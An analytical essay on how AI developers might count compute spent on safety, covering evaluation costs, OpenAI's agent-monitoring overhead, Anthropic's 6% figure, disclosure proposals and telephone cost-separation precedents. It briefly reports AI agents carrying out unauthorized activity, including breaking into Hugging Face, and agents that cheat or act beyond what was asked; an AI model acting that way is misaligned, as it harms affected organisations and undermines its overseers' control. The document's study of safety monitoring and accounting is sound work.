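Evaluation includes several kinds of work. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computers. Alignment tests check whether it behaves as its developer intends, even when it has a chance to cheat. In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Ordinary benchmarks score skills such as coding.

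While models are in use, classifiers also screen customers' requests for misuse, and monitoring systems watch the developer's own agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools.

Three questions help to classify this work, though few of the answers are a plain yes or no.

| Activity | Would a developer with no safety aim do it? | Can the result delay or change a release? | Does the output feed further training? |
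|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly, if customers want the skill, as in computer security | Yes, if the company has set a threshold | Sometimes |
| Alignment tests | Partly, since customers dislike agents that cheat | Yes | Often |
| Red-teaming | Partly, to prevent fraud and bad publicity | Yes | Often, as examples of what to refuse |
| Ordinary benchmarks | Yes | Yes, if the scores disappoint | Yes, by guiding the choice of methods |
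| Misuse classifiers | Partly, to prevent fraud | Yes, if the release has to wait for them | Sometimes, to improve the classifiers |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Partly, to protect its own systems | Yes, if it reveals a serious fault | Often |

Asking what a developer with no safety aim would do is a form of the incremental-cost test. Of the three questions, it is the most useful for working out a safety share, but also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe that developer. Whether a result can delay a release doesn't separate safety work from product work, since poor coding scores can also cause a delay, but it does help show that a safety test is more than publicity. If the output is used in training, hours logged as safety may also have improved the product.

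Even a single company may describe the same work in two ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as a way to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two weeks earlier, lists monitoring among the safeguards that manage risk. An accountant could therefore put the hours spent on monitoring under evaluation or under the cost of running the agents.

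### Why pre-release tests might count as safety

Some companies have promised to act on the results of dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

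OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, after early tests of its unreleased model Astra could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing, paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. Most product tests don't lead to responses this expensive.

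The rule is not automatic, because OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework. Most tests also change nothing, but they can still count as safety costs, just as a smoke alarm does in a year without a fire. A better criterion is whether the company had committed, before the test, to act on a bad result.

Some training runs also serve as tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it assessed models' behavior with smaller-scale training and evaluations. That smaller-scale training resembles evaluation in its purpose, but it probably also taught OpenAI how to make the larger run work better, which the company would have wanted to know anyway.

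### Why they might count as product cost

Companies also have ordinary legal and commercial reasons to test. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Business customers want to know that an agent won't delete their files or invent results, and testing for these faults is the kind of check any manufacturer makes before shipping a product.

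OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes work that is hard to classify as either a safety cost or a product cost. In limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want all of this, and so would a product manager whose agent kept doing things nobody had asked for.

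Tests required by law are still safety work, just as seat belts are safety equipment even though carmakers have to fit them. The legal duty matters only to readers who use the safety share to judge a company's priorities, because every company that obeys the law would run those tests. The required tests count like any others when measuring how much safety work took place.

The law also lets the company decide much of the cost, because a requirement to test does not settle how thorough the tests must be. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied how many tokens an agent could use on each task in a set of hacking tests. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models had an estimated 80% chance of completing rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by the time a skilled person would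 need. A company that stopped at the lower limit could meet a duty to test and still miss a dangerous ability. The limit a company chooses may therefore be better evidence of its priorities than its having run the tests.

### Quality costs

Manufacturers have long had a way to record such work without deciding why it was done. *Quality-cost accounting*, which the American engineer Armand Feigenbaum helped popularize in the 1950s, has three main categories. *Prevention* costs cover work that keeps faults from arising, such as training workers. *Appraisal* costs cover inspection and testing to find faults. *Failure* costs result from the faults themselves. Accountants usually separate faults found before delivery, which lead to scrap and rework, from those found afterwards, which lead to repairs, recalls and lawsuits.

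At an AI developer, safety training and isolated test environments are prevention costs, while red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests are appraisal costs. Ordinary benchmarks are also appraisal costs, so the categories don't separate safety from product quality. But they let a company report all its testing together and then state which faults each test checks for, which is easier to establish than why the company wanted to find them.

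The categories also show why higher safety spending can be a bad sign. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data, after notifying more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Ninety days at that rate would cost $45 million. The investigation is a failure cost. If companies counted such costs as safety work, a company that had an accident would report a larger safety share than one that prevented it.

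Pauses are failure costs as well, but a GPU-hour log may not show them as such. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If the invented company's mixed run used 10,000 chips, a similar pause would free 3.4 million GPU-hours, almost as much as all its pre-release evaluation uses. The log would list those hours as idle time or as whatever other work used the chips.

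### What large evaluations cost

Most published cost figures are for tests of what agents can do, and outside researchers paid for many of those tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $490 per model-benchmark pair. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar total of $46,000 for 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, collects other examples.

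| Evaluation | Approximate cost | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | $8–2,829 | One agent, all tasks |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning competitions | $5,500 | One agent, one attempt at each of 75 competitions, including 1,800 GPU-hours |
| PaperBench, replication of research papers | $9,500 | One agent, 20 papers, including grading |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $40,000 | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, one run each |
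| The same with eight runs each | $320,000 | An estimate |

Even the last figure is less than 1% of the cost of training a leading model, which is $50 million to $100 million according to the article. The invented company's evaluation costs far more. Its 4 million GPU-hours cost $12 million at $3.00 each, enough to repeat the whole leaderboard, at eight runs each, about 37 times.

A developer could still reach that figure, because it tests many versions of a model before releasing one. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a single coding benchmark can cost over $2,200 and that a development cycle may involve dozens of passes. In an extreme case cited in Hugging Face's article, testing all 2,464 saved versions of a family of small research models might cost more than pre-training them did. In the Kalos cluster, by contrast, evaluation made up most of the jobs but took less than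 1% of GPU time. These figures mix retail prices with chip time, so they give only a rough idea of what a developer's own tests cost.

Longer tests also use more compute. If the invented company spent 1.2 million hours on dangerous-capability tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit of 50 million could take up to 24 million hours, more than the mixed run. The real increase would be smaller, because agents finish many tasks early. The extra compute would provide useful information on hacking, where AISI found that agents solved about 8% of tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

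Compute spent on evaluation is a poor measure of how much a company learned. Hugging Face cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups, largely because of the software around the model. *EarlyEval* describes a way to stop a test once a predictor can forecast the result with high confidence. A company that adopted this method could learn nearly as much from its safety tests, but the share of its compute counted as safety work would fall.

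### Twenty percent of what?

The best-known figure for monitoring comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its new system adds compute equal to roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored". At the time, the company required this monitoring when models at least as capable as one it calls Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra used tools. The base for the 20% therefore excludes pre-training, other unmonitored work and the part of reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights.

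News coverage didn't always correctly state what the 20% was a percentage of. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, wrote that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of what it covers, which is close to OpenAI's wording. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also said this, but then described the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even on a cluster that ran only monitored inference, every 100 chips used for inference would need another 20 for monitoring, so monitoring would use 20 of every 120 chips, or about 17%.

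The percentage is lower for a whole training run. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring the 20 servers that generated answers for the larger Olmo 3 model would need 4 more servers, adding 14% to the run's 28 servers. The true figure could be quite different, because OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads. Its system runs a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious cases, so an agent that often looks suspicious costs more to monitor.

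This 20% is also separate from OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment pledge, which was for research. Spending on monitoring would not make up for the missing research.

The invented log has no line for monitoring. If the mixed run was all reinforcement learning and divided its servers as Olmo 3 did, about 14.3 million of its 20 million hours were inference, and monitoring them would take another 2.9 million. Counting the monitoring hours as safety would raise the safety share from 4% to 6.7%. If the company then doubled the mixed run and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 7.7%, whereas without monitoring it would have fallen from 4% to 3.3%. The safety share could therefore rise just because the company was training more agents that needed monitoring.

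Faulhaber's test can't settle whether safety or product should be charged for the monitoring, because no charge to safety satisfies both of its limits. Leaving out the monitoring would save 2.9 million hours, so safety should be charged at least that much. But a company that trained no agents would have nothing to monitor, so the stand-alone cost of monitoring is zero, and safety should be charged no more than zero.

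The contradiction arises because training creates the risk that monitoring guards against. One could therefore charge monitoring to the training run, just as a factory might count the guard on a saw as part of the cost of sawing. One could also call it a safety cost, because the company could have trained the model without monitoring and chose not to. Both views are reasonable, so a published log should list monitoring on its own line, with the number of hours it covered.

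OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, according to Constantin. That doesn't make it a safety cost, since companies also rarely bill customers separately for guarding their buildings. OpenAI's system monitors for data theft and unauthorized access, among other things, and any company with valuable secrets would want to detect those.

### When a test becomes training material

Testing an agent and training it with reinforcement learning both require tasks and a grader to score the attempts, so a company can easily turn a test suite into a training environment. Suppose the invented company spends 1 million GPU-hours testing whether its agents stay within their permissions, and in the next quarter trains a model on the same tasks for 3 million hours. The 3 million hours are clearly training. If the company hadn't planned to reuse the tasks, the original million should still count as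 evaluation, because later reuse doesn't change why the company spent those hours. If it planned the reuse from the start, the hours spent building the suite served both evaluation and training.

Whether training counts as safety or capability work depends largely on what the grader rewards. Rewarding an agent for staying within its permissions is safety training, but the model would get better at hacking if it were rewarded for completing the hacking tasks in a dangerous-capability test, even though the safety team wrote them.

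Training on evaluation tasks also makes them a less reliable test, because the model may score well on them without behaving any better elsewhere. The company then needs a new suite, and it should charge the replacement cost to the training run that used the old one. If it charged that cost to evaluation, it could keep producing training material and report the expense as safety testing.

Sometimes the company reuses the agents' recorded answers for training, rather than the tasks. Suppose the million hours of testing produce records that would have taken 0.4 million hours to generate for training alone. Evaluation's stand-alone cost is 1 million hours. Its incremental cost is 0.6 million, because without the evaluation the company would still have spent 0.4 million hours generating the records. The Shapley value assigns 0.8 million hours to evaluation and 0.2 million to training.

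If the company reuses only what it learned from an evaluation, there is little reason to move any compute hours from evaluation to training. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from its alignment research and evaluations to inform training, as any competent developer would, so moving hours on those grounds would leave almost nothing under evaluation.

### The four million hours

Suppose the invented company's records divide pre-release evaluation as in the table below. The company estimates how much testing it would have done with no safety aim. It also counts the testing hours that a written rule, dated before the tests, linked to a release decision on safety grounds.

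| Type of evaluation | GPU-hours (million) | Would have run with no safety aim | Covered by a written safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Alignment tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Red-teaming | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary benchmarks | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **2.4** | **2.0** |

Counting only the 1.6 million hours that the company would otherwise have skipped gives a safety share of 5.6%. The share is 6.0% when counting the hours covered by a written rule, and 6.4% when counting everything except ordinary benchmarks. It reaches 8% only if coding scores count as safety work, and stays at 4% only if a test for help with biological weapons counts as an ordinary product expense.

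An auditor could check the hours against the log and check when the rules were written. The estimate of how many hours the company would have run with no safety aim is much harder to check, and the company has an interest in keeping it low because it can't count those hours as safety.

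## Counting a dual-purpose run wholly as capability work

A developer can also count any work with a real capability benefit entirely as capability work, however much it also helps safety. Anthropic used this rule for the safety share it published in September 2026, and two proposals in November relied on similar rules. In the invented quarter, all 20 million GPU-hours of the mixed run would count as capability work, and only the 4 million GPU-hours of safety-only experiments would count as safety work.

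Accountants treat by-products similarly. A sawmill usually charges the whole cost of cutting a log to the planks, because the sawdust is worth too little to matter. Supporters of the rule for AI compute favor it because they worry that companies will pass off capability work as safety work, not because they think safety is worth little.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company considered this estimate conservative because it excluded work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage doesn't directly measure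 how much effort goes into safety.

Either omission could make safety's share look much smaller than it is. Suppose mixed runs took a fifth of Anthropic's research compute and, as in the invented run, leaving safety out of them would have saved 15% of their hours. Counting those hours as safety work would raise safety's share from 6% to 9%. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, classifiers use 4% of all compute and research and development uses 68%. With those proportions, adding classifiers to both the safety compute and the research total would raise safety's share from 6% to about 11%. Both calculations are hypothetical and don't estimate Anthropic's actual use.

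The 6% figure could also be too high under the same rule, because Anthropic would have to exclude any research counted in it that turns out to help capability.

A single week can also be unrepresentative. The invented company's safety-only experiments account for about 4.5% of the hours used in an average week. If the company paused the mixed run for a week and left its 10,000 chips idle, the same experiments would account for 6% of the hours used that week.

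Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of the number of chips and the hours they ran. Whether an experiment helped capability is much harder to verify, and the 6% depends on many such judgments. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

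### Verified disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that all leading developers regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. Its main argument is that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so enforcing even limits that don't mention compute requires a full account of the company's compute use.

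A week later, Larsen and Dean described how such disclosures could work:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job. For a research job, the record includes the owner, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that it started. For customer traffic, it includes whether the company later uses the traffic in training.
2. **Classification.** AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, after converting the hours on different chips to a common unit.
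3. **Idle estimate.** The company estimates how much compute was switched off or not in use.
4. **Publication.** The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

Larsen and Dean define capability compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", explicitly including compute for work that also benefits safety. They illustrate this definition with two imaginary disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capability research.

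| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capability** | **66%** | **20%** |

The second row applies the same rule to another kind of dual-purpose compute. Answering a customer's question is product work, but if the company then trains on the conversation, all the compute used for the answer counts as capability. Counting it this way raises the capability total at full speed from 64% to 66%.

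The choice of total also changes how large the shift toward safety looks. If all the other research is safety work, safety's share of all compute rises from 4% to 11%, while its share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%. Much of the increase in its share of research compute comes from the fall in capability research. Even if the other research had stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of research compute would have risen to 17%.

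To discourage relabeling, Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction *f* of that compute is really capability work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is about

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰.

The sample has a 96% chance of including some mislabeled compute if a tenth of the total is mislabeled, but only a 45% chance if 2% is. It is likely to catch large-scale relabeling, provided the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for readers to recognize it.

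This check can find capability work counted as safety work but not the reverse, because nobody samples the capability category for safety work. That makes sense for a limit on capability research. Measuring how much safety work a company does would also require sampling the capability category, to find out how much the rule leaves out.

Larsen and Dean also recommend publishing the disclosures where misreporting has consequences. A company could start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move to the company's own financial disclosures. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that the full-speed company uses for other research. An error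 that large would be tolerable for a capability total of 66% but would make the safety figure nearly useless. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### Why err toward capability?

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of "capabilities activities" such that restricting those activities would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their work to avoid the restriction. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how useful it is.

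The easiest way to satisfy all three is to count everything an AI company does as a capability activity. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt several kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They argue that companies could then use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and that giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping one or both of the narrow exemptions.

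In Larsen and Dean's second disclosure, capability work takes 20% of compute and other research takes 11%. If the safety exemption were dropped and both counted toward a 20% limit, the company would have to cut 11 percentage points from the two combined, and it might well cut safety research first.

For doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The size of this bias should depend on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a job advances capability, *M* the harm from missing it if it does, and *R* the harm from restricting it if it doesn't. Counting the job as capability is better when

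*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R*/(*R* + *M*).

If a legal limit applies to capability work, and missing a capability job is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, any job with more than a 10% chance of advancing capability should count as capability work. A required minimum for safety work calls for a similar bias, because a company could otherwise meet it with misclassified capability work. But a reader who only wants an accurate estimate of safety work may consider the two mistakes equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50%. An experiment with a 20% chance of advancing capability would then count as capability work under the legal limit and as safety work in the neutral estimate.

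Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how the definition classifies activities that use very little compute. That is reasonable when measuring total capability compute, but it can distort the share counted as safety. In the full-speed disclosure, moving one percentage point of compute from safety to capability raises capability research from 64% to 65% but cuts safety research by a quarter, from 4% to 3%. Small jobs can also have large effects. The ten-minute safety run, for example, damaged a model's reasoning.

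### What the rule prevents and what it rewards

The rule's main advantage is that a company can't raise its safety share by adding a safety purpose to work it was going to do anyway. If the invented company divided pre-training by the content of the text, and 5% of the text concerned safety, it could claim another 2 million GPU-hours as safety work. Under the all-capability rule, it can't claim those hours, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether 5% is the right proportion.

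This rule makes the safety share too low. It leaves out the 3 million hours that harmlessness training added to the mixed run, so it fails Faulhaber's test. It is fair to call the resulting 4% a minimum, but wrong to call it the amount the company spends on safety.

The rule is less effective against reorganizing than against relabeling, because a company can separate the two kinds of training. If it trains for helpfulness first, using 17 million hours, and then for harmlessness in a separate run of 5 million, the two runs together use 2 million hours more than the mixed run did. If the second run has no capability benefit, the safety share rises from 4% to 8.8%, although the model may be no safer than before. It could easily be worse in other ways, because safety training done last and on its own can damage a model's reasoning.

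Counting a dual-purpose run wholly as capability work may also discourage companies from using some of the most useful safety methods. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated post written partly for capability researchers, argues that several past and present research projects have advanced both alignment and capability, and encourages more work of this kind. It disputes the common view that alignment work is either unrelated to capability or in conflict with it.

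A company might have two ways to make an agent report its own mistakes. One takes 3 million GPU-hours and also makes the agent better at finishing tasks. The other takes 6 million and has no other benefit. If the company must meet a minimum for safety compute, it gets 6 million hours of credit for the second method and none for the first. If its capability compute is capped, the first method uses 3 million hours of its allowance and the second uses none. Both policies give the company a reason to choose the second method, which takes twice the compute to reach the same result.

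Supporters of the rule can reply that companies already have a commercial reason to use the first method, so a safety minimum should pay for research that companies would otherwise neglect. I find no comparable reply for a capability limit.

Under such a limit, a method that helps both goals competes for hours with projects that help only capability, and the company may prefer those projects.

### Where the threshold lies

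The rule avoids dividing a run, but it requires deciding how much capability benefit makes the run count as capability work. Larsen and Dean's wording varies. They describe capability compute as having "any" positive effect on capability, non-capability research as having "minimal" effects, and safety inference inside the company as having no "significant" ones. They say the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from compute outside the capability category. That may be true for a limit on capability work, but the safety share is very sensitive to which of these thresholds is used.

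Suppose someone could rate how much each of the invented company's safety-only experiments helps capability, compared with an ordinary capability experiment of the same size.

| Capability benefit, compared with ordinary capability work | GPU-hours (million) | Safety share if work up to this level counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Up to 5% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 1.0 | 3.5% |
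| Over 20% | 0.5 | 4.0% |

The share varies fourfold before anyone considers the mixed run. A fixed threshold also means that an experiment rated at 19% might count in full while one rated at 21% counts for nothing. Nobody can measure benefits this precisely. A 3% benefit would often be indistinguishable from normal variation between test scores, and proving that an experiment has no benefit at all is even harder.

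The benefit may also appear years later. Training from human preferences began partly as alignment research and turned out to improve products. A company can classify a job when it starts if it goes by expected benefit, but it would have to keep revising old disclosures if it went by actual benefit.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Measured results might be a better basis for the threshold than judgment. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues scored dozens of models on general capability by combining standard tests, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many safety results correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the team called safetywashing. They proposed defining safety research by goals that researchers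 can separate empirically from general capability, a definition close to the all-capability rule.

These correlations are useful for choosing benchmarks but can't be used to classify a training run. They show that more capable models tend to do better on certain safety tests, not that training for safety makes a model more capable. An ablation tests the effect of safety training more directly. In the Tülu 3 ablation, the safety data barely affected other skills, so it would count as safety work under most thresholds.

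The relationship can also change when training methods change. In the 2025 experiments on the safety tax, training a model to reason made it more accurate but also much more likely to give harmful answers. Correlations among 2024 models are therefore weak evidence about reasoning models, and a company relying on these correlations would need to retest them for each new training method.

### Committing to a share in advance

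Gan's model suggests a different reason to keep dual-purpose work out of a safety commitment. In the model, a regulator sets fixed shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. The shares must keep customers' losses within a budget and must not delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works. For each one, a rule's regret is the probability of catastrophe under that rule minus the probability under the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full information. The regulator picks the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

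In ten of the 13 cases, safety compute doesn't advance capability, and the chosen rule is within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice at every budget Gan considers. Changing the model's other assumptions raises the largest gap, or regret, to at most 1.13 points. When safety work does advance capability, which Gan calls spillover, the regret is between 7.2 and 10.7 points.

The difference arises because spillover changes how much customers lose when the regulator commits to fixed shares. Without spillover, the regulator knows in advance when each capability will arrive and how much customers will lose, whatever safety research achieves. With spillover, more safety compute also speeds up capability progress. In Gan's baseline, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. If a fifth of safety compute also worked as capability research, raising safety's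 share from 5% to 15% by taking compute from serving customers would speed up capability progress by about 2%. Customers would then lose less than expected under some allocations, but a regulator already committed to fixed shares couldn't take advantage of this.

A good argument for the all-capability rule is that a commitment that counts only work without a capability benefit is closer to the ten easier cases. But the mixed run still improves safety even though it is logged as capability research, so a regulator who cuts capability compute may unknowingly cut safety work too.

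The classification also affects where Gan's regulator should find extra compute for safety. At the baseline budget, taking it from capability research is the better choice if that research uses more than about 64% of all compute, regardless of how much of the freed compute customers could later use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's public filing that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those figures include free users and some safety work, so the capability share could be above or below 64%. For a company near that level, moving a large dual-purpose run from one category to the other could reverse the advice, although it would also change the safety share and therefore the 64% threshold.

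## Telecommunications rules for dividing shared network costs

For most of the twentieth century, an American home's phone line carried both local calls, which state commissions regulated, and interstate calls, which federal regulators oversaw. The line cost the same however people used it. Each regulator needed to know its own callers' share of that cost, so governments had to choose an allocation key and defend it in public. Anyone who wants AI developers to report a safety share under a fixed rule can learn from that experience.

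### Why the Supreme Court required a division

In 1923 the Illinois Commerce Commission cut the rates for several kinds of coin-box telephone service in Chicago. Illinois Bell sued, arguing that the new rates would leave it too small a return on its property. A federal court agreed, but it judged the rates using all the company's Chicago property and earnings, including the interstate portion. By the company's calculation, interstate service used only 3.62% of the property, and the court thought separating it would make no difference.

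In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Tel. Co.* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision. A state commission had no authority over interstate rates, so it could not justify low local rates on the theory that the company could earn more from interstate calls. To judge the commission's order, a court had to know how much of the company's property was used for calls within the state.

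The 3.62% left out the telephones, the wires to people's homes and the local equipment that connected them to the long-distance switchboard. The company had charged all of that to service within Illinois because dividing it was difficult. The Court wrote that "extreme nicety is not required", but that a company could not ignore the interstate use of this equipment altogether. Only half of 1% of the calls that Chicago subscribers made went to other states, but the Court wanted the division to reflect the time and labor that calls took as well as their number.

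The Court asked only for a reasonable allocation method, because two governments needed a figure they could both use. Arthur Thomas later demanded a conclusive argument for choosing one method over its rivals.

### Weighted minutes

Regulators called the division of shared network costs *separations*. It was fairly simple for the circuits between cities, because telephone companies built more of them as traffic grew. If a circuit carried only one service's calls, a 1947 manual assigned its whole cost to that service. The manual divided the cost of shared circuits in proportion to each service's minutes of conversation multiplied by miles.

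The cost of local lines was harder to divide. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate service, explained why in *Prescription of Procedures for Separating and Allocating Plant Investment* (1969). A company installs a local line so that a customer can make or receive a call at any time, and the line's cost does not depend on how many minutes the customer talks. Either local or interstate service alone would need the whole line, so the cross-subsidy test allows any split of its cost between the two, including charging all of it to one.

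The FCC started from minutes of use and then adjusted them. Most customers paid a flat monthly fee for local calls but paid for interstate calls by time and distance. This pricing discouraged interstate calls, so the FCC believed that minutes understated interstate service's proper share of the cost.

Let *u* be the interstate share of the minutes on an area's lines and *U* the same share for the whole country. Let *r* be the price of the area's typical interstate call divided by the price of a typical long-distance call nationwide. The last column of the table applies each formula to an imaginary area where *u* is 5%, *U* is 4% and *r* is 1.1.

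| Formula | Interstate share of local line costs | Imaginary area |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes alone | *u* | 5.0% |
| FCC, 1967 | *u* + 2*U* | 13.0% |
| FCC, 1969 | *u* + *U* + *ru* | 14.5% |
| Ozark Plan, 1970 | 0.85*u* + 2*ru* | 15.3% |

The FCC had sensible reasons for changing the 1967 formula. The formula made the same adjustment everywhere, although callers in the middle of the country could never make a domestic call as expensive as one from coast to coast. The adjustment also moved in the wrong direction when prices fell. Lower prices discourage people less from making interstate calls, so the adjustment should shrink. But people would also make more interstate calls, and if *U* rose from 4% to 5%, the adjustment would grow from 8 percentage points to 10.

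Those reasons affected the form of the adjustment but did little to justify its size. The Bell System (AT&T and its local companies) proposed a formula that gave one part a weight of 160%. The FCC rejected that weight as "arbitrary and contrived" because Bell seemed to have picked it for its effect on particular states. But the FCC had based its own 200% figure in 1967 on judgment, and admitted that no precise mathematical method could measure the right amounts.

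An AI developer could make the same kind of argument. Safety researchers who have to wait for spare chips would probably run more experiments if they had priority, so the developer might multiply their use by three. In the invented quarter, safety-only experiments would then rise from 4.5% of the hours used to 13.6%. The developer could check the 4.5% against the log, but not the multiplier.

### How the weights became a policy choice

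The FCC-NARUC Joint Board (1970), made up of federal and state commissioners, presented its Ozark Plan as a technical correction. But Nicholas Johnson, an FCC commissioner who dissented, wrote that Bell had agreed in late 1969 to lower its interstate rates while its local companies were asking the states for increases. The state commissions, by his account, wanted interstate callers to carry more of the cost of local equipment instead. He estimated that the plan moved roughly $130 million in costs to interstate service.

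In dissent, Johnson called the allocations "inherently arbitrary" and said one could argue equally well for charging the shared equipment entirely to interstate calls, entirely to local calls, or in equal thirds to interstate, in-state long-distance and local service. Johnson accepted that there might be a good case for subsidizing local service, but objected that the board had hidden the subsidy in a formula without making that case.

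Commissioner William Symons, who voted for the plan, also judged it by where it put costs. He complained that it did not move enough of them to interstate service and pointed out that amendments from California would move another $69 million.

*Why Local Rates Are Rising* (Johnson 1983) reported that federal and state regulators had changed the cost-sharing formula many times since 1943, always raising the interstate contribution. By 1981 interstate callers were paying more than $7 billion a year toward local lines, about 38% of the revenue from the main interstate services. An average line cost $26 a month. Interstate callers covered about $7 of that, residential customers paid less than $10 for access, and in-state services, such as long-distance calls within a state, covered the other $9.

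Cheap access had a public benefit, since a telephone is worth more when its owner can reach more people. But the subsidy distorted people's choices. Companies recovered it through a charge averaging 14 cents a minute on interstate calls, although an extra minute added nothing to the cost of a line. A business that made 200 five-minute interstate calls a month paid $140 toward local lines. It could save money by buying its own satellite or microwave connection for $100, even if the telephone company could have provided the access for much less. Leland Johnson also cites a 1978 federal study's estimate of about $1.7 billion a year in losses from interstate calls people didn't make.

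The FCC planned to replace the per-minute charges with flat monthly ones, phased in from 1984. By then the Joint Board was also recommending that interstate service bear 25% of the cost of local lines. This round number was no more accurate than the weighted minutes, but it was clearly not a measurement.

### The Joint Cost Order and section 64.901

Competition raised a different question, about which of a company's businesses should pay for the network. William Sharkey's chapter in Young's book describes how AT&T cut its private-line prices after the FCC let large customers build private networks. Suppliers of equipment for the new networks accused AT&T of using profits from its monopoly services to fund the cuts. When analysts divided all of AT&T's costs among its services, private lines earned a lower return than ordinary long-distance calls. AT&T replied that its private-line prices covered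 the service's incremental cost. Most economists sided with AT&T, but the FCC never fully accepted the argument, partly because only AT&T had the data to measure that cost. Outsiders similarly depend on AI developers for data on the incremental cost of safety training.

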